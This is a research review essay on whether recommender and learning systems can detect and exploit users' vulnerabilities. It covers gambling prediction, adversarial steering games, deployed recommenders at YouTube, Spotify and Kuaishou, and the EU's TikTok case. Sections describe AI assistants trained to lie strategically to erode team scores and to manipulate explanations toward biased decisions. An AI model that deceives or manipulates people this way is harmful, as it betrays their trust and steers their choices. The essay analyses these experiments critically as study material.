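*Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) studied customers of a European online casino who had chosen to answer nine questions about problem gambling on its website. After people who answered suspiciously fast were removed, 945 players remained, of whom 248 (26%) scored high enough to be probable problem gamblers. Auer and Griffiths trained two models on the previous 30 days of account data for 80% of the players and tested them on the other 20%. The better model, a random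 forest, had an AUROC of 0.73. The test group contained only about 189 players, so the 95% range is wide, roughly 0.64 to 0.82. They cite an earlier study of online poker players that also reached 0.73, and one of other online gamblers that reached between 0.58 and 0.66.

The amount a person bets can be a misleading sign of problem gambling. The problem gamblers bet less than half as much over the month as the other players (€3,253 versus €7,032), because they gambled on fewer days. But they lost an average of €68 per gambling day, while the others roughly broke even. They also made more deposits per session and more often played until their account was nearly empty.

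One reason these players gambled on fewer days is that 46% of them had taken a break during the month by asking the casino to block their play, compared with 12% of the other players. Breaks were among the model's most important variables, so it partly detects people who have already recognised their problem. A casino looking for people at an earlier stage would have less evidence.

Other studies use self-exclusion as the label for problem gambling. In an analysis of 530 sports bettors described in *Online Problem Gambling*, 70% of those flagged as high-risk after their first month later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. But people close accounts for many reasons. In a study that Auer and Griffiths cite, about half of the players who chose a six-month closure did so within a week of joining.

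### Poor diagnosis can still be profitable

Problem gambling was common among Auer and Griffiths's players, but most serious vulnerabilities are rare in a general population. Suppose 2% of 10,000 users have a particular vulnerability, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 70% (it flags 70% of true cases) and a specificity of 80% (it correctly leaves 80% of everyone else unflagged). The test flags 140 of the 200 vulnerable users and 1,960 of the 9,800 others, so only 6.7% of the people it flags are true cases. If 26% of the population had the vulnerability, about 55% of the people flagged by the same test would be true cases.

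The TikTok classifier is about equally informative. It flagged 46% of the highly likely addicted donors and 13% of the rest, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1, the same as 70% to 20%. So at a prevalence of 2%, about 6.7% of the people it flagged would again be true cases.

A doctor couldn't diagnose anyone on this basis. But 6.7% is above the 4.8% profit threshold from the earlier example, in which exploiting a vulnerable user gains 10 clicks and trying it on anyone else loses 0.5. With those payoffs, the results for 10,000 users are:

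| Whom the system targets | Vulnerable users | Others | Share who are vulnerable | Net clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% | −2,900 |
| People flagged at 70% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 140 | 1,960 | 6.7% | +420 |
| People flagged at AUROC 0.73, 80% specificity | 102 | 1,960 | 4.9% | +40 |
| People flagged at AUROC 0.73, 95% specificity | 43 | 490 | 8.1% | +185 |

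The last two rows assume that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups. They show that exploitation using a model about as accurate as the casino's could gain more clicks than it loses, particularly if the model flagged fewer people. This depends heavily on each mistake losing few clicks. For the test in the second row, the net gain disappears if each mistake loses more than 0.71 clicks, which could easily happen if some wrongly targeted users left the platform.

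### Who is vulnerable, and when

These studies mostly compare people with each other, but exploiting a mood requires knowing when a particular person is in it. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* separates the two by splitting each measurement, such as night-time phone use, into the person's own average and the deviation from it:

xᵢₜ = x̄ᵢ + (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ),

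where i is the person and t is the time. If half of the variation in mood ratings comes from differences between people's averages, a model can explain 50% of it by predicting each person's average every evening. It would still give no information about which evenings are bad.

There is less evidence on changes within a person, and it gives less reason to think a recommender could exploit them. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, data from phone sensors modestly improved predictions of negative mood compared with using each person's average. The improvement for positive mood was small and not statistically significant. The models in *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context* had an average R² of 0.06. For the most predictable participants it reached 0.21 for positive mood and 0.30 for negative mood, but for others the predictions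 were worse than a simple baseline. These models also used repeated questionnaires and information about people's social networks, which an ordinary video app doesn't have.

Unlike phone sensors, a video app can record what a person is watching and how they react to it. In Kelly and Sharot's study, people in a worse mood before a session went on to read slightly more negative pages, although this relationship can reflect lasting differences between people as well as changes in one person's mood. Mood researchers also need many ratings from each person to calibrate their models, whereas a recommender can exploit mood implicitly using only clicks.

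Gambling accounts may provide better clues about when someone is vulnerable. An industry scoring system that Auer and Griffiths describe checks for changes such as a deposit 2.5 times larger than the player's average over the past six months. However, their own study used only one set of questionnaire answers per player, so it can't show whether a sudden change in betting means someone is especially vulnerable that evening.

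### Political identity and factual beliefs

Political identity was among the easier attributes to predict from Likes, but the test was favourable. A Like is a public endorsement, unlike watch time, and the labels came from people who had stated their politics on their profiles. These people may have clearer political tastes than those who left the field blank. *Parsimonious data*, which examines how well a single Facebook Like predicts voting in multiparty systems, notes that most research in this area has predicted overall election results rather than individuals' political orientation.

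None of these studies tested whether a user's factual beliefs can be inferred. A platform could try to guess them from political identity, but errors at each step would add up. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 70% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's believe that unemployment is about to rise. A platform that knew a user's party could guess this belief correctly 70% of the time. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 would identify the party correctly about 77% of the time, so its guesses about the belief would be right only about 61% of the time.

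### People who know the system is watching

Users also form theories about the recommender and act on them. *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 40 people recruited on Reddit, and finds that users change how they interact with recommenders to change what they are shown. Its examples of how this might work include deleting recent activity, browsing in private mode and downvoting a creator to stop similar videos from appearing. One participant had searched through old posts to find out why Facebook seemed to think they were depressed. We can't tell from this sample how common such behaviour is.

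Such changes can make a user's mental state much harder to infer. In the earlier worked example, if susceptible users held back enough to lower their click probability from 0.30 to 0.25, each provocative item would provide only about a quarter as much evidence. But attempts at self-control can also be revealing, as with the gamblers whose breaks helped identify them.

Kelly and Sharot's participants knew they would hand over their browsing history, which may also have changed what they read. However, 46 people later admitted submitting older history instead of browsing during the session, and the pages they had visited were about as negative as everyone else's. The TikTok donors had less opportunity to change their behaviour, because TikTok provides up to 180 days of past viewing. They could still choose whether to donate, and only about one in 15 of the people surveyed ended up in the analysis.

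### Predicting a state is not predicting susceptibility

Even a perfect prediction of someone's mental state would not show how a recommendation would change their behaviour. Suppose a casino sends two customers a bonus offer. One, a problem gambler, deposits €300 that week but would have done so without the offer. The other, an occasional player, deposits €20 and would otherwise have deposited nothing. A model that predicts problem gambling would rank the first customer higher, but the offer changed only the second customer's behaviour. An offer can also affect a problem gambler more than an occasional player, for example if it brings back someone who was trying to quit.

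*Susceptibility to social influence predicts behavior on Facebook* comes closer to measuring susceptibility. Participants answered a questionnaire about how much other people influence them, and rated how likely they would be to like various Facebook topics after their friends had done so. But these Likes were hypothetical, and participants were told to give the highest rating to topics they had already liked, so a high rating could reflect an existing taste instead of their friends' influence. The study also predicts behaviour from a questionnaire, whereas a platform would need to infer susceptibility from behaviour.

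Researchers have studied the question by testing messages tailored to people's traits, but a platform could test for susceptibility directly. In the base-rate example, the test in the second row flags 2,100 people, and exploiting them gains 420 clicks, or 0.2 per person. If users' click totals have a standard deviation of 10, detecting this gain at two standard errors would take about 20,000 flagged users who receive the exploitative recommendations and 20,000 who don't. The test flags 21% of users, so the platform would need to screen about 190,000 people to find these 40,000. That is more than three times as many people as Kosinski and colleagues had, but only about 2% of the ten million users in the VK log.

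## Experiments in which a learned model steers people

Researchers have run small experiments to test whether a learning system can steer people. Volunteers play simple games with the system, which has to learn from their choices.

### Hiding rewards where people won't look

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) includes a game in which a player chooses between two squares 100 times. Each choice brings either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a hidden adversary decides which squares, if any, would pay. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, and its goal is to make the player choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

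Training the adversary on people would have taken too long, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on a simulated player instead. To build the simulation, they took the records of 484 people who had played without an adversary and trained a recurrent network to predict each person's next choice from that person's earlier choices and rewards.

The network summarises a player's history in ten numbers, which serve as an estimate of the player's state. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained the adversary against this network with deep Q-learning, rewarding it whenever the network chose the target. The adversary receives the ten numbers, the network's predicted probability for each square, the trial number and a count of the rewards already placed. When a real person plays, the person makes the choices and the network updates its ten numbers after each one.

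Dezfouli and colleagues tested the adversary on 157 new people. These participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two squares with equal rewards. In simulation the figure was 76.4%, so the effect was about a quarter smaller with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push the network into situations its training data doesn't cover, the same problem that Carroll and colleagues' planner had in its learned simulator.

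In simulated games, the adversary steers the player by placing rewards on the target when the player is likely to choose it and on the other square when the player is not. Once a player has settled on the target, the adversary rewards that choice only some of the time, which saves rewards for later without changing the player's behaviour much. If the player strays, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square. The adversary placed a reward on the other square immediately after each such try, when the player was unlikely to choose it again.

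This kind of steering can work on people with no unusual weakness. A player who tries both squares, finds that only one gives a reward, and then favors it is reasoning sensibly from misleading evidence.

### A hand-written rule did equally well

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) proposed the game in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* as a test of how well researchers can shape choices. They later ran a competition with 3,521 participants. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry, a hand-written rule based on the idea that people like regularity.

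The rule rewards the target in a simple repeating pattern and lengthens the gap between rewards as long as the player stays. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until the player has committed to the target again. The rule places the other option's rewards when the player is probably busy confirming the pattern, and leaves any that remain until the end. The 262 people who played against it chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who faced the neural adversary.

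Competitors could also submit fixed schedules, which place the same rewards on the same trials for everybody. The confidence intervals that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that the best of these reached about 65%. The results for this game are:

| Who chooses | How the rewards are placed | Target choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated Q-learner | Fixed schedule designed by intuition | 55% |
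| Simulated Q-learner | Fixed schedule optimised for a Q-learner | 64% |
| Simulated Q-learner | Fixed schedule optimised for a different model | 53% |
| Simulated Q-learner | Neural adversary trained on Q-learners | 73% |
| Simulated Q-learner | Neural adversary trained on people | 55% |
| People | Best fixed schedule in the competition | about 65% |
| People | Hand-written rule that reacts to choices | 70% |
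| People | Neural adversary trained on people | 70% |

About three quarters of the effect on people therefore required no information about the individual. Reacting to each person's choices added roughly five percentage points, some of which may be due to better design.

The simulated results show that a neural network can help when there is no accurate model of the player. A schedule optimised for the wrong model does worse than one designed by intuition. The neural adversary also does poorly against a type of player it wasn't trained on, but it learned to exploit both Q-learners and people from their recorded choices, without being told how either of them learns. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues needed a good idea about human psychology to design their schedule, and most of the other competitors' ideas worked less well.

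*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, by the competition's organisers, concludes that quantitative models shape behaviour better than psychological principles do. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the success of the hand-written rule, unless it applies only to the fixed schedules.

The rule cost players little. Those who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the others collected 24.6, a difference of 3.4 cents. The effect also varied between players. Its standardised size was 1.16, so if players' results follow a bell curve, about one in eight chose the target less than half the time.

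### How small a state is enough

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) returned to the two-square game with a network of only four units, the size cross-validation selected in all 25 rounds. Because the network was so small, they could map how a player's preference moves after each outcome. They looked for fixed points, which are preferences that stop changing if the same outcome keeps repeating.

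For unrewarded choices of one option, the fixed point was normally −0.24 in log-odds, or choosing that option 44% of the time. Under the adversary it was 1.11, or 75%, so players kept preferring an unrewarding option they would normally drift away from.

George and colleagues also report that a player's normal fixed point predicts susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, and that the 36% of players who resisted were close to indifferent to begin with. If this held up, a platform could pick out susceptible people from their ordinary behaviour before trying to steer them. But the result may be weaker than it looks. The slope was −0.86 logits per logit, which suggests that susceptibility means the change in a player's fixed point. If so, a player who started one logit higher changed by 0.86 logits less and ended up only 0.14 logits higher. The adversary may have brought most players to a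 similar fixed point, in which case the starting point mainly shows how far each had to move. Errors in measuring the starting point would also produce a negative correlation.

Other research supports the idea that a few numbers can summarise a player in a game like this. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) found that networks with one to four units often predicted people's choices as well as larger networks did. In three games with more options or more stages, the best networks had 5 to 20 units.

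A small state can still take a lot of data to learn. In simple animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 trials from a single subject before a network beat conventional psychological models. They reduced the number of trials needed by training a large network on all the subjects, with a learned embedding for each, and then training a small network to imitate its predictions for one subject. For one mouse, 350 trials were then enough.

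These four or ten numbers cover only what a player has learned about two squares in the last few minutes, so they are a poor guide to how many numbers it would take to track someone's mood or beliefs across a catalogue of millions of videos.

### Errors and misplaced trust

In one of Dezfouli and colleagues' other two games, people see 350 shapes in quick succession and must press a key for the common shape but not for the rare one, which appears 10% of the time. The adversary decides when the rare shapes appear and tries to cause as many errors as possible. It receives only the trial number and how many shapes of each kind it has shown, so it draws every player's schedule from the same policy.

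The researchers trained the stand-in network on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others, leaving out anyone who made 32 errors or more. Players made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary placed the rare shapes, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came at random. The adversary had learned to put more rare shapes towards the end, when attention slips, but not so close together that people would become alert again. It therefore implicitly exploits fatigue or boredom, without receiving any information about how the individual is doing.

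The remaining game involves giving something up first to gain later, as the polarising agent did. In each of ten rounds, a player receives 20 units of money and can invest some of it with a trustee. The experimenters triple the investment, and the trustee sends back 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The adversary plays the trustee. It receives the latest investment, the round number and the stand-in network's internal state, which Dezfouli and colleagues list as three numbers for this game.

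An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and sent back nothing in the last round. It returned up to 75% to build trust if a player invested very little early on. With 209 new players, it earned significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalise earnings, played with 155 players and produced a smaller earnings gap than either the first adversary or the random trustee. For example, when a player invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the tripled amount, which left both sides with 20.

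So a learner can discover a delayed exploit that works on real people. However, the delay was only a few rounds, and the stand-in network was trained on data from 232 people who received random repayments, so its data covered every kind of repayment.

### Learning influence from ordinary records

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a system can learn to influence people from records with no examples of successful influence. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two players cook and deliver soup together.

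For the first tests, researchers recorded 25 games between pairs of people. They then changed the scoring, for instance by doubling the reward for soup that the human partner delivers, and trained an agent on the old records with the new scores. In one game, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and walked away. The partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Nobody had used this trick in the recorded games, but some players had put a plate down by mistake and others had picked up a nearby plate. The agent combined the two actions.

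So a system can find an exploit even if its log lacks the full sequence, as long as the log contains the parts and they behave the same way when combined. This doesn't work for a shift in opinion that appears only after ten similar posts, because no shorter part of the sequence produces any of the shift.

In the second set of tests, Hong and colleagues added an estimate of what the partner was trying to do. An encoder turns the last four states of the game into an embedding z of eight numbers, and is trained so that z helps predict the partner's next move. The agent then learns values Q(s, a, z) that depend on z. In a kitchen where tomato soup earned double, the agent blocked its partner's path to the onions until the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

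The agent with the embedding earned more than an agent that received the same recent history but had no separate training step for z. This is some evidence that explicitly estimating a person's hidden state makes that state easier to exploit, even when the raw history contains the same information. Hong and colleagues suspect that a neural network learns the two tasks more easily when they are separate.

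These rewards came from games with only ten real people, each of whom played with every version of the agent. In a simulated control, the agents played with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and could not change. All the agents did about equally well, which suggests that the better agent's advantage depends on changing what its partner does. Hong and colleagues also point out that teams earned more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, since nobody can deliver soup until some has cooked, and people get better with practice.

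### Assistants that give bad advice

In the experiments described so far, the system controls rewards or shares a kitchen with the player, whereas an assistant has to persuade people to rely on it. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. After discussing each question, every student divided influence points among the three students and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points given to those with the right answer.

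For ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it chose in each round whether to lie, and when it lied, it backed the wrong answer of whichever student had the best record so far. A lie costs the team points now but also uses up trust, so the assistant needs a model of how trust changes. Musaffar and colleagues compared two. One was a hand-built cognitive model, which treats trust as a random quantity with the distribution

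trust ~ Beta(1 + w₊n₊, 1 + w₋n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ count the assistant's right and wrong answers and the weights say how strongly people react to each. With both weights equal to 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give an average trust of 0.75, and one more wrong answer lowers it to 0.69. The other was a small neural network that predicted the points from the latest answers and everyone's record over five rounds.

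Scores fell significantly for the 13 teams that faced the neural network assistant (p < 0.01). For the 12 teams that faced the cognitive model assistant, the fall was not significant (p = 0.12). These two results alone don't prove that the assistants' effects differed, but Musaffar and colleagues also compared them directly and found that the neural network lowered scores more (p < 0.05).

It isn't clear how much of this came from a better model of people. The assistants also had different reward functions, and one planned to the end of the game while the other looked five rounds ahead. In the 2026 version of the paper, Musaffar and colleagues say that the cognitive model's predictions were not much less accurate than the other model's. They also measured the damage against rounds in which the assistant was right 75% of the time, so any assistant that was wrong more often might have lowered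 the scores.

The attack also depended on information that a recommender seldom has. The assistant had access to the right answer and to information about which students had it, and the training data included the students' own reports of how much they trusted each other. Teams came to distrust the assistant with the neural network, but only after it had done harm. Musaffar and colleagues say their method suits tasks with immediate, well-defined feedback, and they expect it to be largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

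In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed only the explanation shown beside an AI's advice, which indicated how much each fact had supposedly counted towards that advice. In one of four tasks, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Li and Yin trained a small neural network on the answers of 42 to 80 people per task, and it predicted decisions with 65–79% accuracy. They then searched for explanations for which the network predicted decisions favouring one group, such as men over women.

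New participants who saw these explanations made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks, by one of Li and Yin's two measures of fairness. They rated the explanations as no less useful or transparent than other participants rated ordinary ones. Li and Yin take this as a sign that people don't notice the manipulation, although each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. The network had no information about individual participants, so a model of the average person was again enough to steer people's decisions.

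### Tailoring messages to traits

A system that already knows someone's lasting traits might be able to influence them more. The best-known evidence is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017). They ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people, and used Likes to find audiences who were probably high or low in extraversion or openness. Advertisements that matched the audience's trait got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that didn't.

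These are relative gains on very small numbers. The campaign for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. At that rate, 50% more purchases means about one extra sale for every 20,000 people who see the advertisement.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's system selected which members of each audience saw which advertisement, favouring people likely to respond. The people who saw the matching advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but without random assignment the size of the effect remains uncertain.

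Later experiments did assign messages at random, and they give less support to tailoring:

- Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, first tested which political messages worked on which kinds of people, then targeted new people accordingly. This beat other strategies by 70% or more on average, but mainly on one of two issues, and using more than one personal characteristic brought no further gain.
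- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's demographics and politics shifted opinions by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that was not significant.
- Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater, with a 95% range from 26% to 161%. Without those facts, it was not significantly better than a human.
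- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people. Personalisation added less than one percentage point, and changes to training and prompting mattered much more.

The debate experiment is the most favourable to personalisation, but its headline figure compares GPT-4 given personal facts with people, not with GPT-4 without those facts. The experiment with 77,000 people compares persuasion with and without personal facts on a far larger sample, so it is better evidence of how much the facts contribute.

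A recommender would also have to predict the traits. If a matching message gains as much as a mismatched one loses, a system that was right about 64% of people, as when predicting openness from Likes, would keep only 28% of the benefit of knowing the trait for certain. It could do better by targeting only the people with the most extreme predictions, but it would reach fewer people.

None of this rules out strong effects on people with unusual vulnerabilities. The persuasion experiments tailored messages to common characteristics such as age, party and personality, and they measured average effects. An encouragement to gamble could strongly affect 2% of people and barely change the average.

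### From short games to a feed

A recommender has less control than these adversaries had. In the two-square game, the adversary decides every reward, the player has only two options, and every choice counts clearly for or against the goal. A recommender picks what to show but can't decide whether the viewer enjoys it, and a minute of watch time can have many explanations. It also competes with friends, work and other apps. An average VK user would take more than four days to see 100 items, and any mood from the first evening would probably have passed by then.

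People can also leave a feed, as many of Sparr's simulated centrists did. But these participants had agreed to finish a short paid game, so the adversary could withhold rewards without the risk that they would quit.

The players also had little reason to resist. Participants in the two-square game were paid 40 cents and could win at most 50 cents more, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a square. People probably defend a political belief or a sleep schedule more firmly. The researchers also did not test whether the players' preferences lasted beyond the game, so the results concern momentary choices, while the worry about recommenders is mostly about lasting habits and opinions.

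But a platform has far more data than Dezfouli and colleagues, who trained their stand-in network on about 48,000 choices. The ten million users in the VK log see that many items in about 20 seconds. A platform can also test a policy on real users for months instead of relying on a stand-in, which would avoid the drop in effectiveness that occurred when the adversary moved from the network to people.

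## What deployed systems show

Several companies have published the designs and results of experiments on their own users. The results mostly cover how long users spent on the service, how often they visited and how soon they returned, so most of what outsiders know about harm comes from regulators, lawsuits and confidential documents.

### A learned policy at YouTube

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues describe a part of YouTube's recommender that they trained with a policy-gradient method. A recurrent network summarises each user's history in a vector that they call the "belief on the user state". The policy compares this vector with the vectors of millions of videos. The reward for a recommendation adds up the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours.

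The network leaves out videos the user ignored, because the engineers assume people hardly notice them. A run of ignored videos, which might be a sign of restlessness, therefore does not affect the vector.

The learner also has to work from the records of older recommenders. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues weight each recorded recommendation by

π(a | s) / β(a | s),

the probability that the new policy would show the video divided by the probability that the old recommenders did. If the new policy shows a video 10% of the time and the old ones 2%, the record counts five times. A full correction would multiply these ratios over every later recommendation in the sequence. For a policy that always shows opposing posts, learning from one that did so 5% of the time, each step has a ratio of 20, and ten steps have a combined weight of about ten trillion. A single lucky session could then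 outweigh all the others.

Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the ratio for the current video and cap it at about 20. As a result, the learner values each video based on what happened next under the old recommenders. It can learn that a video leads to later rewards if the old recommenders tended to follow it with the right recommendations, but it will have difficulty finding a strategy whose steps produce rewards only in combination. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several steps, though its learner also trains only on recorded sessions.

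In live tests, the one-step correction had no significant effect on viewing time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of more enjoyment. A later version, adapted to showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%, which they also count as an improvement. Both results may be improvements, but we can't tell from viewing time or the number of videos viewed whether users were enjoying themselves or watching compulsively.

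The tests also provide little evidence about planning ahead, since the old and new versions had the same reward. The learned policy was only one of many components that nominated candidates, which a separate model then ranked.

### Podcasts and the next 60 days

Spotify's engineers have looked much further ahead. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, argue that ordinary user vectors suit this purpose poorly, because a single recommendation barely changes them. They add a record of the user's relationship with each podcast. Once a day, every number z in this record becomes

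z′ = αz + (1 − α)L,

where L is 1 if the user listened to the show that day and 0 if not. Numbers with a small α forget quickly, and those with an α near 1 forget slowly.

For shows that a user has never tried, the system learns from people who discovered each show at least 60 days earlier. It fits a vector V to each show so that V·u predicts on how many of the following 59 days a person with taste vector u came back. The score of a recommendation is

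P(user tries the show) × (1 + V·u).

Suppose Mira has a 10% chance of trying one show, which she would then return to once, and a 6% chance of trying another, which she would return to five times. If the system scores shows by expected viewings, the first gets 0.20 and the second 0.36, so it recommends the second even though she is less likely to play it today.

Spotify tested this with a single recommendation on the home screen, drawn from a short list of shows picked by editors. For 63% of users, the competing methods did not all choose the same show. Among these users, fewer people tried the show that the long-term method recommended, but they spent 81% more minutes on it over 60 days than people spent on the short-term method's choice. The 81% increase applies to one show, which is a small part of anyone's listening. In a nine-week test on a whole row of recommendations, total podcast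 listening in the eighth week rose by 1.7%.

This is the best published evidence that a deployed system can learn a delayed effect on real people. The system learned from recorded outcomes rather than a hand-chosen proxy, and its predictions of how often people would return closely matched their behavior after random assignment. But the engineers supplied much of the structure. Maystre and colleagues explain that general-purpose reinforcement learning would struggle with the noise, because one recommendation is a tiny part of a 60-day experience. They reduced this problem, another case of small action advantages, by tracking one show at a time.

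The extension to familiar shows comes close to measuring susceptibility. It estimates the chance that a user will play a show today if the system recommends it, and subtracts the chance that they would play it anyway. This difference is τ(a) from the first section, with today's listening as the outcome. The method then multiplies it by the effect of a play on later listening. A devoted fan scores low because the recommendation does little to change whether they play the show.

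A listener may want a lasting podcast habit. In a casino app, however, the same formula would rank games by how often each player was likely to come back, and could recommend the most habit-forming games to the players least able to stop.

### Rewarding a quick return

Engineers at the Chinese video app Kuaishou trained a recommender system directly on how soon people come back to the app (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). The system receives the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past reactions, and the videos and reactions from the last three requests. Each request returns six videos. The system chooses them indirectly, by setting eight weights, each between 0 and 4, for models that predict responses such as watch time, likes and comments. The user gets the videos with the highest weighted totals.

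The main objective is to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

where each T is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. With γ = 0.95, a return 14 visits from now counts for about half as much as the next one, and a return 90 visits from now for about 1%. For someone who opens the app three times a day, that is roughly five days and one month. The engineers divide each return time by a prediction of it, so a quick return earns less credit if the person was likely to return quickly anyway. They also add an immediate reward for watch time and interactions, which makes the system a mixture of learning from delayed outcomes and relying on proxies.

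Compared with a standard method of tuning the weights, the system raised the number of times people opened the app by 0.45% and the number of daily users by 0.2% after about 100 days. Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects satisfaction, but it may also reflect compulsion. In Yang and colleagues' study, the TikTok users most likely to be addicted stood out partly by how often they came back, and a reward for short gaps between visits favours that behaviour. People who enjoy an app also come back sooner, and the system receives the same reward whether they return out of enjoyment or compulsion.

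### Proxies and mental rewards

An easier way to pursue long-term use is to reward immediate signals that correlate with it. Maystre and colleagues describe a large video service whose engineers chose five such signals: diversity, repeated consumption, high-quality consumption, persistent topics and revisits to particular pages. Rewarding these signals can have side effects that depend on the user. If someone watches videos about loneliness, for example, rewarding persistent topics could lead the system to keep recommending such videos.

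The newest large sequence models mostly represent the user's history better, but their horizon is still short. YouTube's current user model learns to predict the next 24 hours of watching. *KuaiFormer* (2024), a transformer that picks candidate videos at Kuaishou, raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41% in a one-week test on 10% of users. Kuaishou has 400 million daily users, so even a change of about 0.1% is statistically significant. A company that always keeps the winning version can therefore accumulate changes too small for any user to notice, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

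*MTRec* takes a different approach and tries to infer satisfaction itself. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the rewards that would make that behaviour sensible. A network first learns a value Q(s, a) for each response a, such as a click or a skip, in each situation s. The inferred mental reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[log Σₐ′ exp Q(s′, a′)],

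or the value of the response minus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. The recommender then trains on ordinary clicks plus a term that favours responses with high inferred rewards.

The method works only if users act to maximise their own satisfaction. If someone watches forty clips in bed and wishes she had watched none, the method would tend to misclassify her compulsion as satisfaction. This is another case of the identifiability problem, since the same choices fit different motives.

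The engineers acknowledge that they have no true mental rewards to compare with their estimates, so they offer two indirect checks. Inferred rewards fall over the first ten steps of a sequence, as would be expected if people got tired, and are sometimes low for items people clicked on, as would be expected for disappointing clickbait. Errors in the model could also produce either pattern. In a seven-day live test, the method raised viewing time by about 7% over a model trained on clicks. This is a large commercial gain, but a system that had learned to exploit compulsion could also produce it.

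### How slowly users respond

At Spotify, the benefits of early recommendations took many weeks to appear in full in users' weekly listening. At Kuaishou, the gain in app opens kept growing until about day 100. These delays fit the evidence, cited by Mladenov and colleagues, that people's readiness to click on ads changes over months. They also resemble the slow build-up of satisfaction in the Choc and Kale model.

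Neither company's curve proves that users changed. Kuaishou's recommender was still training, so part of the growth may have come from a better policy. Spotify's users kept discovering new shows, so their listening could grow without any change in their tastes. A company could separate these effects by giving both groups the same recommender after the test. If the people who had the long-term version still listened more, the cause would be a change in them or the shows they now followed. The company could also measure how long the difference lasted.

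One-week tests like those in *KuaiFormer* and *MTRec* would miss most of an effect this slow, whether it helped or harmed the user.

### The case against TikTok

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a person interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess such risks (Article 34) and take effective measures against them (Article 35), as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did neither adequately.

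Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that EU investigators obtained internal TikTok files and data, and examined about 20,000 videos with help from specialists in mental health and system design. They focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed are ineffective, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The officials keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents other researchers from checking the results.

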